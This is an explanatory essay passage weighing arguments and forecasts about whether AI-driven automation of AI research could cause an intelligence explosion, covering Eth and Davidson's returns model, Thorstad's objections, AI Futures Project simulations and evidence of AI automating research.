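Better software can relieve this shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson also expect capable AIs to design better experiments, stop them once the answer is clear, and replace large ones with small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But past researchers could look for easy improvements each time larger computers became available. With fixed hardware, that source of improvements would disappear,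 so k might be higher than history suggests.

Training also causes delay, since a frontier model can take months to train. Developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and developers use the gain to cut a two-month run to a third of its length and make the system ten times larger in computing terms. If every run were shorter than the last, training would delay an explosion without preventing it. Eth and Davidson admit that this might not work, because the systems may need long training runs to keep improving.

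*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives this delay a larger role. It defines the generation time as the time needed to go from one AI to the successor it builds. Capability can't go to infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

In the model with k = 1.5, if the first doubling takes two months, the ninth takes about six days and the twentieth about six hours. If nobody can train and test a successor in less than a week, the model stops being realistic at around the ninth doubling. Growth could still be faster than exponential after that, if each weekly generation brought a larger improvement than the last, but it would never become infinitely fast.

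Data could also be a limit. The AI Futures Project assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Its forecaster Eli Lifland thinks modelling data separately would probably push his forecast dates slightly later, at least where AI-generated data is hard to rely on. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic that AIs can generate useful training data by acting in simulations and in the real world.

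Hardware improves more slowly than software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. If the supply of chips stopped growing, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, unless AI researchers could increase it.

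### Thorstad's doubts and a reply

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues against the strong claim that the general intelligence of AI will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Even exponential growth may be too slow to fit this claim. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, whereas in one of Bostrom's models it takes less than 18 months.

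Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs equally strong evidence, because fast growth often levels off. For example, the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed, and the population is now about eight billion.

He also points out that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put far more people and money into the research.

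These examples show that k is above 1, but not that it is above 2. As productivity fell 18-fold, companies needed about 18 times as much effort, or a little over four doublings, to keep up the same rate of progress. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort, which is well above the threshold of one. Eth and Davidson likewise put r at about 5 for AI chips, though they think this may be an overestimate. Unlike better chips, which didn't automatically supply more chip designers, better AI researchers would add to the research effort.

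Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says that high returns may not last. If k starts at 1.5 but rises by 0.1 with every doubling, the doublings stop getting shorter after the sixth, when the system is at 64 times its starting level. He makes a similar point about Chalmers's evidence for repeated improvement, which comes from the earliest years of computing, before the easy discoveries ran out. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do, but they see no reason to think that the first AI that can do all of a researcher's work will be close to that limit.

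He also raises bottlenecks as an objection. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps become instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. Physical limits also slow hardware progress. Companies have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His last objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. This is a useful warning against equating more computing with more intelligence, but the linear result depends on the unit used to measure performance. When a chess program's Elo rating rises linearly, its expected odds improve exponentially.

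In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to criticisms of this kind by separating weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. They conclude that both versions deserve serious attention, which is a weaker claim than saying that either is true.

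The disagreement is therefore partly about how much growth would matter. Eth and Davidson describe a fizzle with an r of 0.7, in which the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. Software would still become about 30 times as capable in a little under a year. Thorstad could fairly say that this isn't an accelerating explosion, but a government would have very little time to regulate the system.

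### How often do simulations reach superintelligence quickly?

The AI Futures Project deals with the uncertainty by running its model many times with different values for the unknown quantities. In each run, it estimates the time from when an AI can replace a company's entire coding staff to when superintelligence is reached. The table shows the results with Lifland's choice of values, and his own forecast after adjusting for factors the model leaves out.

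| Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Simulations | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

In the other 57% of simulations, superintelligence takes at least three years or doesn't arrive. Sometimes the acceleration dies out, and the company needs more computing power to get any further. The 57% can also include simulations with slow, steady progress, so it doesn't measure how often the acceleration dies out.

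The simulations in which AI progresses fastest usually depend on research taste. As AI improves, its taste improves, but new ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better programming. Better programming helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Earlier work by Davidson and Houlden looked mainly at efficiency trends instead.

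Lifland's forecast is faster than the simulations partly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These would probably take longer to have an effect, so he changes the three-year figure much more than the one-year figure.

The percentages summarize informed guesses rather than measured frequencies. The AI Futures Project says only some of the model's values come from data. The model also calculates general abilities very roughly from abilities in AI research, so it can't show whether an excellent AI researcher would soon be excellent at everything else. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the project's forecasters, trusts the model more on when automation will arrive than on how fast progress will be afterward.

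### What AI has achieved in AI research

Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how far AI has automated AI research, since nobody knows when growth will start to level off. Most of the results that Eth and Davidson collected in March 2025 concern single parts of that research, and the models involved are now old.

At that time, the best AI systems could outperform human experts on some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, but people did better when they had longer. METR also tested OpenAI's o1-preview on seven tasks meant to capture the hard parts of frontier AI research. The model made progress on two of them, building software around other language models and fine-tuning those models (training them further for a particular purpose), but made no meaningful progress on the other five.

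Several AI researchers told Eth and Davidson that GitHub Copilot, which completes computer code, had roughly doubled their programming productivity. These are impressions rather than measurements, and greatly speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole by much less. If programming takes a fifth of a research project's time, doubling its speed would make the project about 1.11 times as fast, and making it 50 times as fast would raise that only to 1.24. The benefit could be larger if researchers used the time they saved to try more ideas.

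*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists other successes, such as a more efficient way to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), but calls them minor examples of partial automation. AI has done worse on more open-ended tasks. In METR's November test, for example, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful.

If AI sped up research as a whole, software should improve faster. Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If AI shortened the doubling time to six months, that would still be within the range, so a measurement this imprecise couldn't detect the change. Eth and Davidson guess that AI able to do all the research might cut the doubling time to a month or two, which would be much easier to detect.

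None of these results measures k, which depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before. Estimating k would require records of research effort and software progress over several generations of AI, with the effect of extra chips removed. Eth and Davidson propose that companies measure their software progress continuously and share the results with trusted outsiders. They also suggest that companies agree to take extra precautions before exceeding some multiple of the recent pace, such as five times.
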